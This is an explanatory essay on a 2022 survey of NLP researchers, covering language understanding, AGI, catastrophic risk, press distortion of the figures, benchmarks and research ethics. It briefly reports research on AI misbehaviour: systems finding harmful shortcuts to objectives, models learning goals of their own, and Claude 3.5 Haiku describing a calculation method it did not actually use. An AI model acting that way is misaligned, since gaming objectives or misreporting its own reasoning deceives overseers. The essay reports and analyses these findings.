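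The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to be a better test. A system must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The designers hoped that answering correctly would require common sense. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. Morgenstern replied that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Quanta Magazine reported in December 2021 that models had scored about 97% on one set of these sentences, roughly the same as humans. Researchers had also found unintended clues that made the sentences easier than they looked, which supports Morgenstern's reply, although a sceptic who responds to every success this way will never have to change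 their mind.

Experience of this sort may explain why only 36% of respondents agreed that text-only benchmarks could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% would agree. Since 51% thought a text-only model could understand language, at least 15% must have believed that such a model could understand but that text-only benchmarks could not measure how well. If the two answers had been unrelated, this share would have been about 33% (0.51 × 0.64). The true share was probably between 15% and 33%, because answers to the questions about understanding tended to be positively correlated.

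These respondents' answers were consistent. A student can learn physics from a textbook, but a multiple-choice exam may not distinguish that student from one who has memorised past papers. The examiner might learn more by watching the student work. Similarly, researchers might learn more about a language model by examining its internal states or testing what it can do outside text.

Bender and Koller hold almost the opposite pair of views. They deny that a model trained only on text can understand language, but they expect a sensitive enough text-only conversation to reveal the lack of understanding. They could still reject the survey's statement about measurement, because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems, while A in their thought experiment can ask the octopus anything.

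### Four senses of "understand"

The survey left "understand" undefined, and the word has no agreed definition in 2026 either, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes. At least four senses are in use. Take the sentence "The soup is too salty." A system might understand it in the sense that

- it responds as a person who understood would, for example by suggesting more water;
- it has internal representations from which it can draw the right conclusions, such as that a pinch more salt would make things worse;
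- it can connect "soup" and "salty" with actual soup and an actual taste;
- it consciously grasps what the sentence says.

The table shows how one hypothetical researcher would answer the three statements under each sense of "understand". This researcher thinks that a large enough text-only model would converse as well as a person and have internal representations that supported sound inferences, but would be connected with the world only through what people had written. The researcher thinks that a multimodal model would have a direct connection, but that neither model would be conscious. The researcher also thinks that benchmarks can measure behaviour but cannot distinguish good representations from clever memorisation.

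| Sense of "understand" | A text-only model could | A multimodal model could | Text-only benchmarks can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate behaviour | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Sound inference from internal representations | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Reference to the world | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Conscious grasp | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |

The survey's totals would result if 36% of respondents had answered as in the first row, 15% as in the second, 16% as in the third and 33% as in the fourth. Differences over the word "understand" could therefore have produced these results on their own. Many other combinations would give the same totals, so we cannot tell from this what respondents had in mind.

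Some senses of "understand" are more useful in research than others. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott complains that arguments about understanding often turn into arguments about conscious experience, and sets consciousness aside without denying that it may be related to understanding. This makes the question easier to investigate, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks "understanding" means conscious grasp.

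### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Four years and several generations of models later, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as still "deeply divided". Doubts about models' behaviour have weakened the most, now that systems converse fluently and solve research-level mathematics problems. But many philosophers do not regard behaviour as decisive. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews work that draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who connected the meaning of words with their use in shared activities. O'Connor, for example, concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether models take part in such activities as people do. *Asymmetric Communication* itself considers it more basic to ask where meaning arises when a person talks to a model, including what the person contributes by interpreting the replies.

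Other researchers have looked for understanding inside the models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They could still work out from the network's internal state which squares held which pieces. When they altered that state to represent a different position, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The network had apparently learned to keep track of the board, as the octopus would have to keep track of the islands.

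The Othello result is some of the best evidence that learning from form can produce more than memorized forms. It applies only imperfectly to language, because a list of Othello moves determines the whole position, while a conversation leaves out most of the world. It also doesn't address reference, since the network has no contact with a physical board.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from inside models make it increasingly hard to defend the view that they merely imitate linguistic patterns. They say that interpreting these findings requires a theory of understanding, and propose one with several tiers instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also find that models, unlike people, use several different mechanisms in parallel. For example, in 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and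 59, and found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Whether this counts as understanding addition depends on whether understanding requires adding as people do, or being able to explain correctly how one did it.

Evidence of this kind bears mainly on inference. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, for instance, describe understanding as causal knowledge of concepts, and treat concepts as internal models of the world and of oneself. Researchers can look for such models in a network. A critic who thinks understanding requires reference can accept everything these researchers find and still object, as *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* does, that the patterns are "patterns in human language about the world". Nobody has proposed an experiment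 on a model's internal states that would settle whether it is conscious.

Today's leading systems are also poor evidence about the text-only model in the survey's first statement, because most of them learn from images as well as text. Many also learn by writing programs and getting back the results of running them, which Bender and Koller said were missing from Java code. If such a system understands language, that may show only that the survey's statement about multimodal models is true.

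## Artificial general intelligence and the risk of catastrophe

Respondents were almost as divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI) as over whether a model could understand language. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI's possible development and its "benefits/risks" should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI. On average, respondents had predicted 56% and 57% agreement.

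Researchers could agree with either statement without committing to a date for AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 2150 could sincerely call GPT-3 a significant step towards it, as could someone who expected it in 2030. The first statement mentioned benefits as well as risks, so enthusiasts had as much reason to agree with it as people who were worried.

Michael and colleagues found that 74% of respondents who wanted AGI to be a priority thought recent work was a significant step towards it, compared with 37% of the others. About 43% of all respondents therefore accepted both statements (0.58 × 0.74), and about 26% rejected both. About 15% wanted the field to make AGI a priority but did not think recent models had brought it significantly closer. Another 15% or so saw significant steps towards AGI but did not want NLP researchers to give it priority, perhaps because they thought the job belonged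 to another field.

### Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

A larger majority, 73%, agreed that automation of labour by AI "could plausibly lead" to economic and social change this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Respondents had predicted 57%, which is consistent with their guesses leaning towards the middle.

The statement did not mention AGI. Michael and colleagues report that 23% of respondents found a revolution of this size plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority. That is more than half of the 42% who rejected AGI as a priority. The combination is reasonable, since software could replace many office workers without broadly human-level abilities. Michael and colleagues suggest that the field could discuss the large-scale effects of its work without first settling the argument about AGI.

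The statement also did not specify whether the change would be good or bad, and it covered changes as late as 2100. The word "soon" appeared only in the chart label, "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change". Some respondents may also have assumed the change would come soon, if they instead answered the easier question that Michael and colleagues suggest, whether AI would "make things very weird and different pretty soon".

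### The catastrophe statement, word by word

The fourth statement called it "plausible" that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" could result this century from "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". On average, respondents predicted that 37% would agree, and 36% did. Agreement was higher among women and under-represented minorities.

"Plausible" is the hardest word to interpret. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it can mean either possible or likely, and that the difference is enormous when the subject is a global catastrophe. The statement contains two hedges, "plausible" and "could", so a respondent who read it literally could agree while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Another might have taken "plausible" to mean that the danger deserves serious attention.

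Some respondents objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" because they attributed every such decision to the people who chose the training data and the design, decided what to test and put the system to use. Someone with this view could reject the statement and still fear what careless people might do with AI. The wording also left it unclear whether misuse counted. Software that chooses an army's targets arguably makes the decision itself, but a terrorist who follows a chatbot's instructions for making a pathogen is the one deciding. A respondent who feared only the second kind of misuse therefore had a good reason to disagree with the statement.

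The team meant "all-out nuclear war" to indicate how bad the catastrophe would be, but some respondents thought the question was about nuclear war itself. They called the idea ridiculous because nobody would hand an AI the "big red button". Others pictured AI as only one of several sources of information, and thought its mistake could be disastrous at a tense moment between states. For example, a program that monitors satellite images might wrongly report a missile launch because of a pattern unlike anything in its training data, leaving officers a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. A respondent could consider such a false alarm quite likely even if they dismissed the idea of giving an AI control of nuclear weapons.

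A catastrophe of this size need not involve nuclear weapons. Michael and colleagues did not ask respondents how one might happen, but they cite three works on possible causes. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about machines far more capable than people, whose goals may conflict with human ones. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described more ordinary accidents, such as a system finding a harmful shortcut to the objective its designers gave it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model could learn an objective of its own that differs from the one its developers trained it to pursue.

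Several respondents thought nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that the 36% figure understates the share of people seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. This is probably right, since someone can be seriously concerned about mass unemployment or surveillance without expecting anything as bad as a nuclear war. But the figure may also far overstate the share who thought a catastrophe likely, because respondents could consider one "plausible" without thinking it likely.

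The phrase "this century" covered the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Even if the chance of catastrophe were only 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one over that time would be 1 − 0.999⁷⁸, or about 7.5%. Respondents who thought only about the next decade might have dismissed a risk they would have taken seriously over a lifetime.

### Why 36% is not a probability

Two imaginary fields of 100 researchers can produce the same result from very different beliefs. In the first field, everyone calls a catastrophe plausible if its chance is at least 1%. Suppose 36 researchers put the chance at 2% and the other 64 put it at 0.1%. Agreement is 36%, and the average estimate is

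0.36 × 2% + 0.64 × 0.1% ≈ 0.8%.

In the second field, "plausible" means more likely than not. Here 36 researchers put the chance at 60% and 64 put it at 20%. Agreement is again 36%, but the average estimate is

0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 20% ≈ 34%.

The people who disagree in the second field think a catastrophe ten times as likely as the people who agree in the first.

In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, but possibly none of them expected one. Respondents had no common threshold for "plausible", so two people who both put the chance at 5% could have given opposite answers. Respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues would answer, but this doesn't show that they all read the statement the same way.

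### Optimists who found catastrophe plausible

Most respondents who found a catastrophe plausible were optimistic about their own field. Overall, 87% agreed that future NLP research would have a positive impact on the world "on net". Of these optimists, 32% also found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect NLP's impact to be good. The two groups together reproduce the overall figure:

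0.87 × 32% + 0.13 × 60% ≈ 28% + 8% = 36%.

The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Catastrophe plausible | Catastrophe not plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP's future impact good | 28% | 59% | 87% |
| NLP's future impact not good | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Total | 36% | 64% | 100% |

By this calculation, nearly four-fifths of the people who found a catastrophe plausible (28 of 36) still expected NLP research to do more good than harm. Pessimists about NLP were almost twice as likely as optimists to find a catastrophe plausible, but there were too few of them to make up much of the 36%.

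Michael and colleagues report a lower figure, 23%, for respondents who held both views, most likely because they divided by all 327 respondents, including those who opted out of either statement. In that case, 23% is about 75 people. If those 75 are 28% of the people who took a side on both statements, about 270 people did so and the other 57 or so (17%) opted out at least once, which fits the survey's low opt-out rates. The paper's appendix is the better place to look up the figure, because the main text of the 2023 version gives the wrong question numbers for both statements. A separate group, also 23%, found revolutionary change plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority.

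To explain the overlap, Michael and colleagues suggest that many respondents may have thought a catastrophe plausible but unlikely, or thought the possible benefits outweighed the danger. A simpler explanation is that one statement was about the effects of NLP research, while the other was about AI and machine learning systems in general, which include the software in weapons and power grids. A researcher could fear autonomous weapons and still think machine translation is beneficial.

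### How the figure travelled

Press coverage of the result began in September 2022, when New Scientist reported that a third of scientists working on AI thought it could cause a global disaster. Felton's article for the website IFLScience, *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes* (2022), kept the word "plausible" and reported the objections to the phrase "all-out nuclear war". But it also said that many in the field believed AI could lead to "humanity's destruction", a much worse outcome than the statement required. Stealth Optional's *A third of AI scientists believe Artificial Intelligence can end the world*, which drew on New Scientist's report, claimed that Michael had asked 327 scientists whether AI could end the world.

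A second wave of coverage began the following April with the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report credited the survey to "a group of American researchers" and named Michael and colleagues under each chart. The charts had only the short labels, which respondents never saw. The label for the fourth statement, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", omitted "plausible" and "this century". Stanford HAI wrote that "only 36%" held this view, while news headlines presented the same number as alarming.

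Many reporters mistakenly attributed the survey to Stanford. In Fortune, Bove (2023) attributed the answers to "researchers surveyed by Stanford" in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. Bove wrote that many experts expected a watershed for society but that 36% "don't mean that as a positive". This treats the 36% as pessimists, although most of them expected NLP's impact to be good. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that 36% had warned about "entrusting advanced versions of A.I. with important decisions", a phrase that was not in the questionnaire. The Jerusalem Post seems to have taken "nuclear" literally, since it went on to discuss the use of AI in nuclear science.

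In the Fox News article *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) was more careful in some ways, crediting researchers from three universities and noting that more respondents had disagreed than agreed. But the headline presented an opinion about plausibility as a prediction, and the article misquoted the survey statement as "It is possible that" AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe.

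IT-Online published text with the same misquotation from Atlas VPN, a company that sells internet privacy software. Both versions also had the misprint "a least as bad", so one probably copied the other or both copied a third. Atlas VPN opened its text with a much larger error, claiming that over a third of experts believed AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Tampa Free Press repeated that sentence in *AI Could Cause A ‘Nuclear-Level Catastrophe’ New Stanford Study Finds*, although the headline used "could".

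Changing "plausible" to "possible" is a less obvious error than changing "could" to "will", but it distorts the majority's view. If the statement had begun "It is possible", the 64% who disagreed would have been claiming that such a catastrophe was impossible, a claim that very few people who think something unlikely would make.

Futurism, which wrongly reported that Stanford had conducted the survey, told readers that the figure covered an AI making a choice on its own and excluded human misuse. The word "decisions" in the statement makes that a natural reading, but the respondents' comments show that not all of them shared it.

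### Surveys that asked for a probability

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, avoids the vagueness of "plausible" by asking researchers for probabilities. About 700 people answered its 2022 survey, which ended weeks after the NLP survey closed. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. In October 2023, AI Impacts ran a new survey with mostly the same questions, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues.

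In 2023, researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. Headlines saying that scientists saw a "5% chance" of extinction therefore did not show how widely the researchers disagreed.

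*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. That figure is close to the 36% in the NLP survey who considered a catastrophe plausible, but the similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the questions differed in almost every respect. It doesn't show that the 36% took "plausible" to mean "at least 10%".

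| Survey | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, caused by AI decisions | This century | 36% agreed it was plausible |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI advances | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | If AI can outperform humans at all tasks | 38% gave at least 10% |

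Extinction would be at least as bad as a nuclear war, so it can't be more likely than the catastrophe described in the NLP survey if both are judged over the same period and from the same causes. But the extinction question in the table had no deadline, and "AI advances" could include misuse by people. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10%, mostly after 2100 or through deliberate misuse, and still reject the NLP statement. Another might accept the statement because they fear a terrible war this century, but put the chance of extinction close to zero because they think humanity would survive.

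The condition in the last row also matters. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that AI outperforms humans at everything by 2100, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it ever does. The chance that AI reaches this milestone by 2100 and such an outcome follows is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%, so quoting the 10% without the condition would overstate this risk by a factor of two.

Similar beliefs can sound very different when worded differently. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, said it was important that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible" that advanced AI destroys humanity. She considered the general belief in a risk that was not tiny "much more telling" than the exact percentage. Yet most NLP researchers did not agree that a lesser catastrophe was plausible. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could easily belong to both majorities,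 because they might consider 5% too high to call strongly implausible and too low to call plausible.

The two surveys do agree that many researchers are both hopeful and substantially worried about AI. AI Impacts found that 68% of its respondents thought human-level machine intelligence more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, and that nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. About a third of the whole sample therefore held both views, compared with 28% in the NLP survey. Because the AI Impacts respondents gave probabilities, their answers make it more believable that many NLP researchers also found a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely.

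Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same extinction question as the AI Impacts respondents, gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event. People had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, but the organisers had also changed the wording and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters of the participants in a survey forecasting AI progress in 2025 gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from human-level machine intelligence. It characterised them roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

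Critics have raised a similar concern about AI Impacts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics. She had been invited but ignored the request, as she usually does with requests from strangers. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, whom OODA Loop also quotes, doubted that expert surveys were much use as forecasts, given their poor record. That criticism applies equally to surveys that ask for a well-defined probability and to those that ask whether people agree with a vague statement.

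No comparable survey has published newer figures than those from 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, and the human answers were still the 1,321 from 2023. That month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests considerable worry, but it cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because a researcher who sees a 2% chance may think that is enough reason to slow down, while one who sees a 20% chance may believe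 that a slowdown would only put less careful developers in front.

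## Industry, benchmarks, research quality and ethics

Respondents agreed much more about the state of their own field than about AGI. Of those who took a side, 86% expected industry rather than academia to produce the most widely cited papers of the next ten years, and 77% thought private firms had too much influence "in guiding the trajectory of the field". If the same people took a side on both questions, at least 63% held both views (86 + 77 − 100).

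### Industry's papers and industry's models

For that 63%, a high citation count can't have been a simple sign of merit, and some respondents said so in their comments. Michael and colleagues suggest that resentment arose because a few companies controlled the systems researchers wanted to study, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and because these companies' widely cited work drew effort away from other research.

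Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) report in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* that 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology in 2021 cited BERT, a Google model, which shows how concentrated the field had become. They also interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. One, who worked on language models in industry, compared them to the Large Hadron Collider, a single instrument shared by a whole science, although most large language models, unlike the collider, are not public projects. Another worried about "an upper class of AI", with everyone else building on models they could not reproduce.

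The forecast about citations runs until 2032, and the evidence so far is mixed. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry funded 10% of all papers, other funders supported 51%, and 39% had no funding. Industry's share of the highly cited papers was therefore about

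(0.10 × 12) ÷ (0.10 × 12 + 0.51 × 4 + 0.39 × 2) ≈ 30%.

That is three times industry's share of all papers, but far from a majority. The true share may be higher, because the study counted only acknowledged funding, and company employees may not acknowledge their employer.

More recent counts look worse for the forecast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while academia produced the most every year. These counts cover all of AI, put joint industry-academic papers in a separate category, and may change as the newer papers gain citations. The forecast could also come true if "most widely-cited" means the top three papers instead of the top hundred.

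Industry has kept its influence even as its share of top papers has fallen. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. A company that publishes little about a model can still determine what thousands of researchers work on, so citations have become a worse measure of the influence that worried respondents.

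### Whether funding and jobs will collapse

The survey defined an "NLP winter" as a fall in funding and job opportunities of at least 50% from their peak. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years, and 62% expected one within 30 years. Anyone who expects a winter by 2032 should also expect one by 2052, so about 32% must have thought it would come between those dates. Many others said they did not know enough to answer.

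Because a winter was defined by the fall from the peak, it could still leave the field with more money than it had in 2022. If funding tripled and then halved, that would count as a winter, but NLP would still have 1.5 times its 2022 funding.

Respondents may also have imagined different causes. Michael and colleagues mention that progress could stall or that a few rich laboratories could monopolise it. Some respondents suggested that NLP might stop being distinct from the rest of AI. In that case, researchers could keep their jobs under another name while "NLP" funding disappeared from the statistics.

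AI investment shows no sign of a winter. Quartz, reporting on Stanford's 2026 figures, put private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These totals don't reliably indicate how many jobs there are in NLP research, since a company can spend more on AI while employing fewer people to work on language. A boom also raises the peak against which any later decline would be measured.

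### Dubious science

Sixty-seven percent of respondents agreed that most published NLP research was "of dubious scientific value". In the comments, people asked what counted as dubious and who should decide. The harshest reading is that most papers address ill-posed questions and report meaningless results. A milder one is that many findings are unimportant or do not hold in other settings, which, as Michael and colleagues point out, would not make NLP unusual among the sciences.

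Of the respondents, 67% thought most NLP research was dubious and 89% thought the field had done good overall, so at least 56% must have held both views. The two are compatible, since a few papers may have done most of the good, and a paper can improve a translation system without explaining why the improvement works.

The interviews help explain the low opinion of published work. Interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that after an important new method appears, a wave of papers applies it to one task after another, which one called "picking the low-hanging fruit". When the easy results run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws or look for something new. Most interviewees thought little of the papers that collect the easy results, but several had written them early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. One joked that theirs were among their most cited. Researchers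 who call most of the field's output dubious may be including some of their own work.

The field's growth made research quality harder to control. The number of people publishing in ACL venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and a senior interviewee complained that most reviewers were now junior. One team discovered an hour before a deadline that its student authors had used two different tokenizers, programs that split text into pieces for a model. The team submitted the paper anyway, reasoning that fixing the mistake could only improve the results. Another interviewee had used shared evaluation code that greatly inflated scores on a well-known dataset. Unreliable results can get published in these ways without fraud, though these anecdotes are not evidence of how common such errors are.

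### Anonymous review

Reviewers may judge a paper more kindly if they know it comes from a famous laboratory. At the time of the survey, ACL tried to prevent this by forbidding authors to post a version under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the end of the review. Authors who had not already posted their work had to wait months to circulate it, which was a drawback in a fast-moving field. Many machine learning conferences had looser rules. Still, 63% of respondents agreed that anonymity was valuable enough to justify such restrictions.

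ACL dropped the rule less than two years later. On 12 January 2024 it adopted a working group's recommendations, which let authors post and discuss their papers under their own names at any time, starting with the February deadline. The submitted copy must still be anonymous, and ACL warns authors against publicising their papers too widely. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the society's conferences, now gives priority to reviewers who do not know who wrote a paper.

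The decision came from ACL's executive committee, not from a vote of its members, so it does not show that researchers changed their minds. ACL also kept the aim of anonymous review, though it now relies more on choosing suitable reviewers than on restricting authors.

### Why a better score can mislead

In the survey, 88% of respondents agreed that the field focused too much on "optimizing performance on benchmarks", the largest majority on any question about research practice. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark as a task with a particular format, a dataset of correct answers and a metric. A translation benchmark, for example, might consist of 1,000 English sentences, a German translation of each, and a formula that scores a system's output by how many word sequences it shares with that translation. To optimise performance, researchers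 change the system, run the test again and keep the changes that raise the score.

A higher benchmark score may not mean a better system, because the test can contain accidental clues. In natural language inference, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the people who wrote the test often used "nobody" in the contradictions, a system can do well by looking for that word without comparing the sentences. A metric can also give a good translation a low score because its wording differs from the translation in the dataset.

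People may not even agree on what a task is. Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defined tasks. Machine translation averaged 5.26 and natural language inference 3.93. Ratings for sentiment analysis, which usually means deciding whether a text is positive or negative, ranged from 2 to 6. If readers disagree about whether "not bad" is praise, a perfect score may only show that a system matches the test designers' opinion.

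Luck also matters when many teams compete. Suppose 20 systems, each able to answer 90% of all possible questions correctly, take a test of 1,000 questions. The typical chance error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect. Small gains still call for caution, and an interviewee described the immediate goal of a typical paper as "to get another 2%".

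Senior interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that researchers in the field had once all known each other and judged a system by watching a demonstration. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field became too large for that. One interviewee also credited Anthony Tether, who took over the US defence research agency DARPA in 2001, with demanding new scores every year. Supporters said that benchmarks helped the field abandon elegant methods that did not work. Critics said that they also cut off funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which remained out of favour until about 2011.

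Many interviewees still considered benchmarks necessary, though nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. The survey's 88% is consistent with that view. Michael and colleagues write in their abstract that the field overestimated its own belief in "the usefulness of benchmarks", but a researcher can find a benchmark useful and still think that too many people are trying to get the best score on it.

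Better models have since also made benchmarks go out of date faster. Interviewees recalled that researchers had worked on labelling parts of speech for about 20 years, while newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months before models reached top scores. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) warns that the ability to measure AI is improving more slowly than AI itself.

### Research on the wrong track

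Respondents were more divided over whether most research in four areas over the previous five years was "on the wrong track". For model architectures (network designs), 37% agreed that it was, compared with 41% for open-ended text generation, 42% for interpreting black-box models and 50% for building explainable models. Interpreting a black-box model means trying to work out how an existing system reaches its answers, whereas an explainable model is designed to make its reasons visible from the start.

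Michael and colleagues chose these areas because researchers already disagreed about them. In 2019, for example, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights to explain a model's answers. These weights determine how much the model draws on each word, but Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could often produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

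The team deliberately left "on the wrong track" vague to capture general attitudes. One respondent asked whether the phrase meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions. Researchers could agree because they thought explanations were essential but current methods were poor, or because they thought the whole aim was hopeless. We therefore cannot tell from the 50% figure whether critics wanted less research on explainable models or better research.

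### Harm and misuse

Large majorities of respondents thought NLP research had done good "on net" (89%) and would continue to (87%). A net benefit can still include serious harms, and only 25% agreed that better data and more accurate models could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems of current systems. Greater accuracy can make some problems worse, as with a program that identifies anonymous dissidents by their writing style.

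Most respondents (74%) agreed that ethical considerations "can sometimes" be at odds with scientific progress. Private messages, for example, might be excellent data for studying conversation, but using them without permission would be wrong. The other 26% disagreed, and some argued in the comments that unethical "progress" is not progress at all, or is bound to be pseudoscience. Nobody commented that scientific benefits should come before ethics.

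Of the respondents, 48% agreed that it is "inherently unethical" to develop systems that predict people's psychological characteristics, such as emotions, gender identity and sexual orientation. Some respondents objected to grouping a passing mood with a lasting trait. Others said their answer depended on the data a system used or on whether the law protected the characteristic. Michael and colleagues concluded that they should have asked several questions instead of one. The European Union's AI Act later made similar distinctions. Its first bans, which took effect in February 2025, covered most uses of AI to infer emotions from faces or voices in workplaces and schools, but not emotion recognition in general.

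Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that it is unethical to "build and publicly release" a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Under the milder ethics code that ACL has adopted, professionals should consider whether people will use their work responsibly. The survey judgment depends heavily on how one interprets "easily", since almost any fluent text generator can write spam. The form of release matters too, because a company can block abusive users from a model it offers only through its own servers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

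Keeping models on company servers also gives companies more control over research. Since 59% of respondents agreed with the statement on misuse and 77% thought that private firms had too much influence, at least 36% must have held both views. For them, restricting access would reduce misuse but add to private firms' influence. Stanford HAI reports that 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 were released through a developer's interface, the most common form of release.

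### Carbon emissions and regulation

In the 2022 survey, 60% of respondents agreed that NLP researchers should treat the carbon footprint of training large models as a major concern. Michael and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in large-scale machine learning grew 300,000-fold in the six years to 2019, doubling about every four months. They also cite Patterson and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that more efficient models and better energy management could soon make training emissions level off.

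Emissions from the largest training runs have become substantial. Stanford HAI gives an estimate of 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which is roughly what 4,000 Americans emit in a year. One model's emissions are not enough to disprove a forecast about total emissions from training, but they give little support to the hope that the total would soon level off. The survey's statement covered only training, but running models for users also takes energy and water. AI data centres now have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

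41% agreed that governments should regulate "the development and deployment of NLP systems", and 31% of respondents had predicted that fewer than a fifth would. The team meant the statement to cover any regulation, but respondents wanted to know which uses it included and whether general laws on privacy or energy counted. Someone who wanted rules for deployed products but not for research could reasonably have disagreed with it. Since 77% thought private firms had too much influence, at least 36% must have held that view without agreeing that governments should regulate NLP.

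The European Union's 2024 AI Act mostly regulates particular uses of AI, though it also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of academics has fallen sharply, according to Stanford figures reported by SiliconANGLE (2026).

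## Which answers went together and which groups differed

Respondents who thought private firms had too much influence on NLP also tended to think the field focused too much on scale. Michael and colleagues measured such links with rank correlation, which ranks respondents from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement on each of two statements and compares the two rankings. The result is +1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

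The table gives some of the strongest correlations between statements in different sections of the questionnaire. Statements in the same section were usually more strongly correlated, as one would expect of questions on the same subject.

| Statement, in brief | Other statement, in brief | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.43 |
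| A text-only model could understand language | Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | +0.42 |
| Most published NLP research is dubious | Most research on architectures is on the wrong track | +0.40 |
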